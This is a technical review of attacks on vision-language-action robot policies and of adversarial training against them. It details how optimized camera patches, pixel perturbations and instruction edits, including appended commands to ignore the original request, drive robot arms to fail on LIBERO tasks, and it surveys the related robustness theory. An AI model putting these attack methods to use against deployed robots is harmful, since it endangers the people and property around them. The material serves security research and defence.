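# Adversarial training of vision-language-action robot policies

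## Background: robot policies, attacks on them and adversarial training

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements without separate software for perception or planning. Researchers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks under human control. The policy inherits much of that model's general knowledge, along with a weakness also found in image classifiers. A small, deliberately chosen change to the input can produce a badly wrong output. For example, a printed sticker on a table can be enough to make a robot arm miss the bowl.

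Adversarial training is a standard remedy for this weakness. An algorithm searches for the inputs that degrade the network's performance most, and training adjusts the network's weights until it responds correctly to them. For VLA policies, this nearly always means fine-tuning, which is further training of a policy that already works.

### One control step

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes three parts that modern VLA policies share: a vision encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder, or action head. In OpenVLA, for example, an open policy with 7 billion parameters, each step begins with a single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The vision encoder divides the image into small squares and turns each one into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes its contents. Two pretrained networks, SigLIP and DINOv2,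 do this in parallel, and the encoder joins their results.

A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts the feature vectors into the format the language backbone uses for words. The backbone, Llama 2, receives a sequence of 256 image vectors and the words of the instruction, and produces an action of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card.

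OpenVLA keeps no memory of earlier frames; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as one. A sticker that stays in view therefore affects the model anew at every step. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a small mistake at one step changes what the camera records at the next, and the deviation can grow over a long task. One difference from fooling an image classifier is that an attack on a robot can succeed without causing a large error on any single frame.

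### Tokens, flows and four policies

The policies in this literature differ most in their last part, the action head. A language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA turns movements into tokens. For each of the seven action dimensions, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into 256 equal bins, and the tokens for these bins replace the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Training works as it does for text, by penalizing the model when it gives low probability to the correct next token.

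π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching instead. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, attach an "action expert" of 300 million parameters to a vision-language model of 3 billion. It starts from pure random noise in the shape of an action chunk, meaning a sequence of 50 future actions, and refines that noise in ten small steps:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

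Here $A^{\tau}$ is the partly refined chunk, $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions), $o$ is everything the robot currently observes, and $v_\theta$ is the direction of correction that the network predicts. To train the network, the developers blend demonstrated actions with noise and penalize it when its predicted direction differs from the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The trained network produces continuous actions, without rounding them into bins, at up to 50 actions a second.

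Two more policies recur. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning recipe. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) developed the recipe by testing one design choice at a time. The policy predicts eight actions in a single pass and outputs them as plain numbers. It is trained to minimize the absolute difference between its actions and the demonstrated ones. The full version also takes input from a wrist camera and the robot's own state. SmolVLA (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, *SmolVLA*, 2025) is a flow-matching policy small enough to train on one graphics card. Its developers train only the action expert and leave the vision-language model frozen, whereas OpenVLA's developers found that fine-tuning the vision encoder was crucial for good performance.

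| Policy | Parameters | Inputs besides the instruction | Output | Average success on LIBERO, unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | one image | one action, as seven tokens | 76.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion (base model) | two images, robot state | chunk of 8 actions, by regression | 97.1% |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | two or three images, joint angles | chunk of 50 actions, by flow matching | 94.2% (Kim and colleagues), 86.0% (Shukor and colleagues) |
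| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | one or more images, robot state | chunk of 50 actions, by flow matching | 87.3% |

The two figures for π0 differ by eight points, which is a good reason to check how each policy was set up before comparing success rates across papers.

### What the attacker can change

Attacks reach a VLA policy through three channels. The first is the adversarial patch, a localized image or printed sticker optimized to make the policy fail when a camera sees it. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as a replacement of pixels:

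$$v \oplus \delta = (1-p)\odot v + p \odot \delta$$

where $v$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the patch, $p$ a mask equal to 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel. The limit on a patch is its area. Its colours can be anything, and it need not be subtle. In the LIBERO experiments of *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) it covers 5% of the image. That paper also tests a random, non-optimized patch of the same kind, a control worth looking for in any study, since covering part of a scene can hurt a policy without any cleverness in the pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) spells out what a patch attacker typically cannot do: alter the model, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction.

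A whole-frame perturbation changes every pixel, but only slightly. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) allows a change of at most 4/255, which means that no colour value moves by more than four on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People would hardly notice it. The attacker has to alter the image after the camera has taken it, so the attack requires access to the data stream and can't be carried out by placing a printed object in the scene.

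The third channel is the instruction. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) replace the words that most affect the policy's output, such as changing a named object to "it", "red" to "blue" or "left-most" to "on the left". They also append commands to ignore the original request. Some of these edits are awkward tests of robustness, because a robot that reaches for the blue cup when the instruction names the blue cup has arguably done nothing wrong. In *RobustVLA*, by contrast, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) base their defence on the assumption that a perturbed input keeps its meaning and the correct action stays the same. Their 17 kinds of perturbation cover observations, instructions, the environment and the robot's actions, and many of them, such as motion blur or dead pixels, are ordinary faults that can occur without an attacker.

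### What the attacker knows

Yan and colleagues distinguish two levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the complete policy, including its weights and gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. A black-box attacker can only observe what the policy does.

Much of the VLA literature falls between the two. UADA, a patch attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, needs access to every parameter of the policy because it backpropagates from OpenVLA's action tokens. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) of Xu and colleagues needs access only to the encoders. It optimizes a patch to move the image's feature vectors far from their clean values and disrupt their match with the instruction. EDPA never computes an action, so it can be used against policies with quite different action heads.

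Requiring access to a policy's encoder limits attackers less than it might seem, because so many policies are built from public models. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimized patches entirely on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model behind OpenVLA, and the patches still lowered OpenVLA's success. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) considers an attacker who has a public VLA policy and targets private versions fine-tuned from it for tasks the attacker has never seen. In both cases, keeping the final weights secret seems to offer little protection.

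### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average error on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $x$ and $y$ are an input and its correct answer, both drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. For a VLA policy, $x$ is the images and the instruction, and $y$ is the action in the demonstration. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The loss $L$ grows with the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The inner maximization is an attack that looks for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer minimization trains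 the network on the inputs changed this way.

If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, no allowed attack works. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. A policy trained to resist patches may still fail when someone perturbs the whole frame, so researchers have to test that case experimentally.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

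$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at each pixel shows whether making that pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The algorithm uses only this sign. It moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, applies the projection $\Pi$ to bring any pixel beyond the limit back within it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker relying on gradients would not do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, which are very different from a robot policy with billions of parameters. The search also takes a lot of compute, since every inner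 step needs a forward and backward pass through the network.

VLA studies modify the formula in several ways. The formula gives each image its own worst change, but a printed patch has to work on every frame of an episode, so EDPA looks for a single $\delta$ that does the most harm on average. This adversary is weaker but more realistic. The loss is also only a proxy for task success, because it measures the error on one frame or one chunk. Guo and colleagues found that π0's flow-matching loss correlated closely with task success (−0.95). Their inner search uses PGD to perturb the demonstrated actions instead of the pixels.

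Domain randomization is an alternative that takes less computation, because it varies the training inputs at random within set ranges instead of searching for the most harmful one. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train an object detector purely on simulated images and then ran the detector on real ones. For every training image they drew new textures, new lights, up to ten distracting objects and a camera position within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) defines the objective as a plain average of the loss over such random settings, whereas Mądry and colleagues use the maximum.

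The difference matters most when harmful inputs are rare. A patch covering 5% of OpenVLA's image consists of about 7,500 colour values, and random sampling will almost never produce the pattern that an optimizer would find. A policy could therefore perform well on average while remaining vulnerable to the worst-case patch. The difference matters less for blur and bad lighting, which random sampling produces often.

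### Keeping score

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. VLA researchers mostly ignore that purpose and use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. In Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it must choose between two identical bowls by their location. In Object, it handles a different item in each task. Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed but changes what the robot should do with them, and Long has tasks that require several actions in sequence. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and an episode counts as a success only when every condition in the task's goal is true, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it.

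Clean success is the percentage of episodes a policy completes without any attack or perturbation. Attacked success is the percentage it completes under a stated attack. Many attack papers instead report the failure rate, which is 100 minus attacked success. Kim and colleagues run 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite, while Shukor and colleagues run 10 per task. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 episodes and 3 with 100, so a drop of a point or two in clean success on a single suite is hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers also usually test a policy on the tasks it was fine-tuned on, so high clean success is little evidence that the policy can handle new objects or scenes. Adversarial training could damage that ability without lowering clean success.

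A policy's success rate under attack depends heavily on whether the attack was optimized before or after the policy was hardened. A fixed attack is optimized against the original policy and then tried on the hardened one, while an adaptive attack is optimized afresh against the hardened policy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker builds the attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the stated threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed how easily researchers fall short of this standard. They circumvented thirteen published defences even though the defenders had attempted adaptive tests, and they concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tuned by hand to the defence.

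By that measure, the adaptive tests of VLA policies are modest. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rerun the EDPA attack on each hardened policy for the same 50,000 optimization steps, without redesigning it. Even this roughly halved one hardened policy's success rate under attack. They also attack OpenVLA-OFT's two cameras separately and together, since a policy may still succeed using one clean view when the other is compromised.

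A success rate under attack therefore means little unless we know the attack channel, the attacker's access, the cameras affected and whether the attack was fixed or adaptive. The experiments are meant to measure how much hardening raises that success rate under each of those conditions, and how much it reduces clean success and generalization.

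## Attack experiments on undefended policies

An adversarial patch in view of the camera can reduce OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from about three quarters of episodes to zero. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICCV 2025) was among the first papers to show this. Later attacks, which adversarial training must also handle, need less access to the policy or defeat policies that had seemed much harder to fool.

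### Patches aimed at the action

In OpenVLA, neighbouring action tokens stand for values only about 0.007 apart, so an attack that merely makes the policy choose a wrong token may barely change the arm's movement. Wang and colleagues' Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) therefore pushes each predicted movement towards whichever end of its range is farther from the correct value. Their Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) works on the three position values together to turn the gripper away from its proper path.

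In simulation, UADA cut average success from 76.5% to 0%, and UPA cut it to 10.3%. A patch of random noise left it at 71.7%. A baseline attack that only tries to make the tokens wrong also cut success to less than 1%, so the argument about bins mattered less here than one might expect. UADA's advantage appeared when the patch had to work in a new setting. Wang and colleagues optimized patches on recordings of real robots, using the base OpenVLA model, and then tested them on the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO. Success was still 0% with UADA, compared with 21% to 26% with the baseline and 29.3% with UPA.

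Another attack was designed to force a single action value to zero throughout an episode. Targeting any one of the position values reduced the success rate to below 1%, but targeting the rotation around the x-axis left it at 32.4%, apparently because many tasks don't depend on that rotation. The size of an action error is therefore an imperfect guide to whether the task will fail, which matters for any defence that trains against action error.

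### Patches aimed at the encoder

EDPA disrupts the encoder's features instead of the action. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it reduced OpenVLA's average success rate from 74.7% to 0%, while UADA and UPA each reduced it to 2.6%.

Their random patch also lowered success by 21 points, to 53.3%. The loss in the earlier study was only 5 points, although both teams used OpenVLA and patches of 50 by 50 pixels. Placement may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues chose positions that didn't cover objects or the robot, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes hide something important. A defence can recover performance lost to a blocked view without learning anything about adversarial patterns.

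Newer policies held up better. EDPA raised the average failure rate by 62.0 points on OpenVLA-OFT and 31.4 points on π0, leaving them with 35.2% and 53.9% success. Xu and colleagues suggest that the wrist camera helps, since both policies have one and OpenVLA does not. Like Wang and colleagues, they noticed that their patches looked a little like robot arms. They suspect that the encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image, and that π0 suffers less because its pretraining already included wrist-camera images. These explanations are plausible, but the three policies also differ in backbone, training data and action head, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

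### Are flow-matching policies naturally robust?

π0's better results fit a broader claim that flow-matching policies resist adversarial inputs. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, cite Guo and colleagues' benchmark as evidence for that claim and call the robustness "largely illusory". Their attack, DRIFT, distorts the direction of correction that π0 predicts at the first of its ten refinement steps. Each later step builds on the last, so an early error carries through to the finished movement. Patches aimed at any one of the first six steps broke almost every task, while patches aimed at one of the last four did almost nothing.

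The DRIFT patch for π0 covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, just over the gripper. It reduced π0's average success rate from 95.0% to about 0.2%. π0's successor, π0.5, withstood a patch of that size, but one twice as wide reduced its success rate from 97.3% to about 0.7%. In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, long before the arm was near an object, and stayed closed as the arm wandered about.

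The main camera's view stayed clean in these tests, so a second camera does not guarantee safety. The table below gives average success on LIBERO. Tae and Lee's figures are converted from the share of otherwise solvable tasks that each patch caused the policy to fail.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0% (UADA) | Wang and colleagues |
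| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% (EDPA) | Xu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% (EDPA) | Xu and colleagues |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% (EDPA) | Xu and colleagues |
| π0 | 95.0% | 91.6% | 0.2% (DRIFT) | Tae and Lee |
| π0.5 | 97.3% | 91.0% | 0.7% (DRIFT) | Tae and Lee |

I would not read more into flow matching than this: it makes a policy harder to attack with methods designed for other policies.

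Tae and Lee's comparison with older attacks is less convincing than DRIFT's own result. They say the older attacks are weak because they ignore the refinement steps, but their version of UADA passes gradients through all ten. It broke an average of 34.7% of π0.5's Spatial tasks over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points, which would fit one run breaking nearly all of them and two breaking almost none. They also gave every attack 500 optimization steps, whereas Xu and colleagues gave EDPA up to 50,000. Better-optimized versions of the older attacks might have done much more damage.

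DRIFT requires access to the policy's weights and was tested only in simulation, with the patch at the same spot in every frame. A patch made for π0 caused π0.5 to fail only 8.9% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, even at the larger patch size, and one made for π0.5 caused π0 to fail 24.7%. Flow-matching policies may therefore still be fairly hard to attack without their weights.

When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's colours could move from a plain grey start, the attack caused at most 8.2% of tasks to fail at a limit of 5% of the colour range, but 97% at a limit of 10%. A defender who trained only on patches within the 5% limit would therefore see few of the patches that cause failures.

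### Attackers with less to go on

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who don't have the target policy. Their attack, UPA-RFAS (not a version of UPA), optimizes a patch on OpenVLA and then uses it against other policies. On an OpenVLA-OFT model fine-tuned on all four LIBERO suites, the attack reduced success from 98.25% to 5.75%, while patches made with Wang and colleagues' objectives left success between 41% and 69%. On OpenVLA-OFT models fine-tuned on one suite each, UPA-RFAS reduced success from 97% to 43.5%.

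The same approach transferred strongly between relatives of OpenVLA but had little effect on π0. π0's success rate fell from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% when the patch came from a model trained on real-robot data. Much of this small drop could come from the patch blocking the view, because Xu and colleagues' random patches lowered π0's success rate by nearly five points, and Lu and colleagues give no random-patch result for π0.

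In an ablation using the patch from real-robot data, the full attack left the single-suite OpenVLA-OFT models at 61.5% success. Removing the objective that displaces the encoder's features raised this to 85.75%, while removing any one of the other main components raised it by two points at most. The attack seems to carry over between related policies because they share enough visual features, which is a good reason to harden the encoder. Patch size also mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues found 79.75% success with a patch covering 3% of the image and 20.75% with one covering 10%, so a defence that works against a 5% patch may not work against one twice that size.

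An attacker may not need to see much of the task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that is optimized using only the opening frames of an episode and kept fixed for the rest. OpenVLA's average task success under attack was 41% when the patch was optimized on 10 frames and 19% when it was optimized on 30. Thirty frames is a small part of a LIBERO episode, which could run for 220 to 520 steps in these tests. The attacker still needs access to the model's internals, including its attention maps.

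By the paper's definition, success on Long was still 88% when UADA was limited to 10 frames. Other studies find that OpenVLA completes only about half its episodes on that suite with no attack, so the comparison between 10 and 30 frames is probably more reliable than either absolute number. The group also printed a patch 18 centimetres square and stood it in a real robot's workspace. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. They didn't test an ordinary print of the same size, so it is unknown how much of the drop was due to the pattern itself.

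Simple image filtering did not reliably stop these attacks. JPEG compression and blurring changed the 30-frame attack's average success rate by less than two points. Stronger compression removed most of DRIFT's effect on three of the four suites, but when Tae and Lee optimized the patch with the compression included, the share of tasks it caused to fail rose from 2% to 28.7%.

Harmful patterns can also work on curved surfaces. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put an optimized texture on a sphere of 3-centimetre radius and placed it at random positions in the workspace. They needed no gradients from the policy. Instead, they ran it repeatedly with slightly different textures and adjusted the texture according to how the robot behaved, which took about a week on one data-centre graphics card. The targets were π0 and the 1.2-billion-parameter diffusion policy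 RDT, on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The sphere reduced average success by between 31.2% and 39.9%. In harder scenes success dropped to about 2%, but those scenes also had random lighting, altered materials and irrelevant objects, so the sphere wasn't the only difficulty.

A policy that learns to ignore a flat square during adversarial training could still fail with the sphere. Most patch training pastes such a square onto the image, whereas the sphere's appearance changes with the viewing angle and the arm can partly hide it.

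### After the patch is gone

All these tests keep the attack in place until the episode ends. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if it stops earlier. They first ran EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT for whole episodes, and the policy's success rate was 9% on Long and 20% on Goal, close to the 13.6% and 19.2% that Xu and colleagues had found. They then saved the simulator's state partway through attacked episodes, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for the remaining steps.

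After five action chunks under attack, or two seconds of movement, the policy went on to complete only 36.2% of the Long episodes. Starting from the corresponding point in unattacked episodes, it completed all of them. To test whether the size of the errors explained the difference, Wu and colleagues added random errors of the same size to the policy's actions. The policy then recovered in 89.9% of episodes, or 87.0% when the errors always pointed the same way. After a random patch, it recovered in 95.7%. On Goal, it recovered in 39.3% of episodes after the attack and in at least 85.4% in every control. Something about the path that the optimized patch produces makes recovery harder, but the experiments don't identify what it is.

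Some of the failed episodes might have succeeded with more time, since no object left the workspace and every failure occurred because the robot ran out of steps. OpenVLA showed a similar pattern in a smaller test of 33 episodes, recovering in 3.0% of them after EDPA and 42.4% after a random patch.

Intervening late in an attack is less effective. Wu and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on states that attacks had produced. They switched it on while the patch was still visible. On Long, the undefended policy completed 7.7% of the selected episodes. Switching on the adapter after one chunk raised this to 47.4%, but switching it on after five chunks raised it to only 20.5%. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on patched demonstrations gave nearly the same figures, 48.7% and 21.8%. Each run had only 26 episodes, so small differences mean little, but the delay clearly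 mattered more than the choice between these two training methods.

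## What theory predicts about robustness and its price

Adversarial training could make a policy worse at its ordinary tasks, and it could fail to help a robot that an attack has already pushed off course. Researchers have proved results about both risks, but mostly for image classifiers, idealized imitation learners and small control problems. Several of the assumptions behind these results fail for a VLA policy, which changes what we should expect the experiments to show.

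### Cues that help accuracy and hurt robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

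Suppose $p$ is 0.95, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 predicts it more than 99% of the time, because averaging reduces the noise by a factor of 100. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and their average then predicts the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

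Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under this attack. With $p$ at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. To reach 99%, it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong one is wrong. The attack makes the weak features disagree with the strong one in the 95% of cases where the strong one is right, so following them there gives the wrong answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More training data would not remove this tradeoff.

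Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images don't look like this. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in these experiments can usually change each value by at most 0.031. If all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to $r$. They concluded that the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from the training methods. But their proof shows only that such a classifier exists, and the robust networks they tested did much worse on new images than on training images.

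Neither argument is conclusive for a robot. A patch can change colours by any amount, so a margin of 0.212 does not protect against it. A robot's correct action usually varies smoothly with the scene, and a slightly wrong movement often does no harm, but some decisions are abrupt, such as when to close the gripper. In LIBERO's Goal suite, only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, so a policy that became less sensitive to wording could lose information it needs.

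The idea of a useful cue that an attacker can fake does carry over. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoder overfits to the robot arm's appearance, which would be an example. Tsipras and colleagues point out that classifiers trained separately on the same kind of data will rely on the same weak features, so attacks should transfer between them. That fits Lu and colleagues' finding that patches transferred well among models related to OpenVLA but hardly affected π0.

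The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it could raise clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when there were more. A LIBERO task has only 50 demonstrations, but the policy has already been trained on a huge pretraining set, so it isn't obvious which result to expect.

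### TRADES: a clean term and a stability term

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. One is its ordinary error. The other, the boundary error, is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but some allowed change would flip the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

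$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, $X'$ is any input within distance $\epsilon$ of $X$, and $\phi$ is a loss that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second, which doesn't use the correct label $Y$, rewards giving the same answer on clean and perturbed inputs. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on stability.

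Stability under attack is useful only if the model also performs its task well. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the labels alternate along a line in intervals of width $\epsilon$. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, while a classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Similarly, a policy that doesn't use its camera input is unaffected by any patch, but it is useless.

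Guo and colleagues adapted the TRADES objective to π0. They add a weighted loss under worst-case action noise to the ordinary flow-matching loss. Their added term compares the network's prediction with a target computed from the perturbed demonstration, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's own prediction on the clean input. They say TRADES provides the optimal trade-off, but the original proof shows only that one upper bound on a classifier's error is the tightest that holds for every data distribution, and it doesn't cover flow matching.

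### Where the errors might go

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) proves that an adversarially trained robot controller's expected loss is at least as high outside the regions covered by that training as inside them. This follows almost directly from the paper's assumptions that training continues until the worst loss inside the regions drops below a threshold, and that the total training loss stays above that threshold. The theorem compares two regions for the same network, not the network before and after adversarial training, so it doesn't prove that adversarial training makes anything worse.

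They also argue that the new errors should lie near the edges of the trained regions, because training on one input shouldn't affect distant ones. That is doubtful for a VLA policy, which uses the same encoder weights for every task.

A larger network might reduce the accuracy lost in making a policy robust. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that a network needs at least $nd$ parameters to smoothly fit $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. One LIBERO suite has 500 demonstrations. If each has roughly 100 frames, which is a guess, and each frame has about 150,000 colour values, $nd$ is 7.5 billion, close to OpenVLA's parameter count. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the real requirement is probably much lower, and the theorem doesn't rule out a robust VLA policy of the usual size.

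Results from control theory suggest that the loss of ordinary performance from added robustness depends on the task. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that for linear systems this loss is small when the controller can easily push the system in every direction. In its simulations, poor control and poor sensing together made the loss worse. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies controllers that estimate their state from a camera. More varied training data made these controllers more robust to changes in the sensor but less accurate under normal conditions, so domain randomization may also reduce ordinary performance.

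### How small errors add up

A loss of accuracy matters more for a robot than for a classifier, because a robot has to get a long series of actions right. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and each step has the same independent chance of a mistake that ruins the episode. At 0.1% per step, the robot succeeds $0.999^{200}$ of the time, or 82%. At 1%, it succeeds 13% of the time. If adversarial training raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, success would fall to 67%, even though the average error on the demonstrations might hardly change.

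Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitation-trained policy's extra loss relative to the demonstrator can grow with the square of the task's length. The policy learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered. After an error, it may reach an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to err again. If its error rate in the demonstrator's situations is $\epsilon$ and the loss at each of $T$ steps is at most 1, its total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. This is because it would make about $T\epsilon$ errors in the demonstrator's situations, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps.

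But LIBERO scores only whether the task was completed, so each episode counts as either 0 or 1. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general form of the bound, which shrinks to about $T\epsilon$ in this case. For 200 steps with $\epsilon$ = 0.1%, that is a loss of at most about 20 percentage points in success rate, close to the 18 in the example. The quadratic law therefore describes time spent off course better than it describes success rates.

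Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. But $\epsilon$ now has to be the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects these by running the policy, asking the expert what it should have done at each step, and retraining on the answers. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, querying an expert gives no advantage over plain imitation.

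The kind of output also matters. Foster and colleagues showed that imitation with the logarithmic loss, which OpenVLA's token training uses, can avoid quadratic growth. They assume that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly. Their strongest result also assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, which human operators don't do.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system that settles down by itself. In their simulation, applying no control at all eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy. Their theorem for such stable systems covers smooth, deterministic policies that choose one action at a time, so it doesn't apply to OpenVLA's binned actions or the action chunks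 of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and SmolVLA. But they also proved that if the system can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. A bowl slipping from a gripper is unstable in this sense, since it won't return to the grasp by itself.

Chunks also reduce the number of decisions. A 200-step task takes OpenVLA-OFT 25 chunks of eight actions, and a 1% chance of failure per chunk would leave 78% success. That gain disappears if each chunk is about eight times as likely to fail as a single action. Researchers disagree about how much chunks help with compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports a large effect. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks mainly help policies with little memory imitate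 demonstrators who act on what they remember. When the demonstrators in four simulated tasks responded only to the current state, replanning after nearly every action generally worked best. Longer chunks also delay the robot's response to its own errors.

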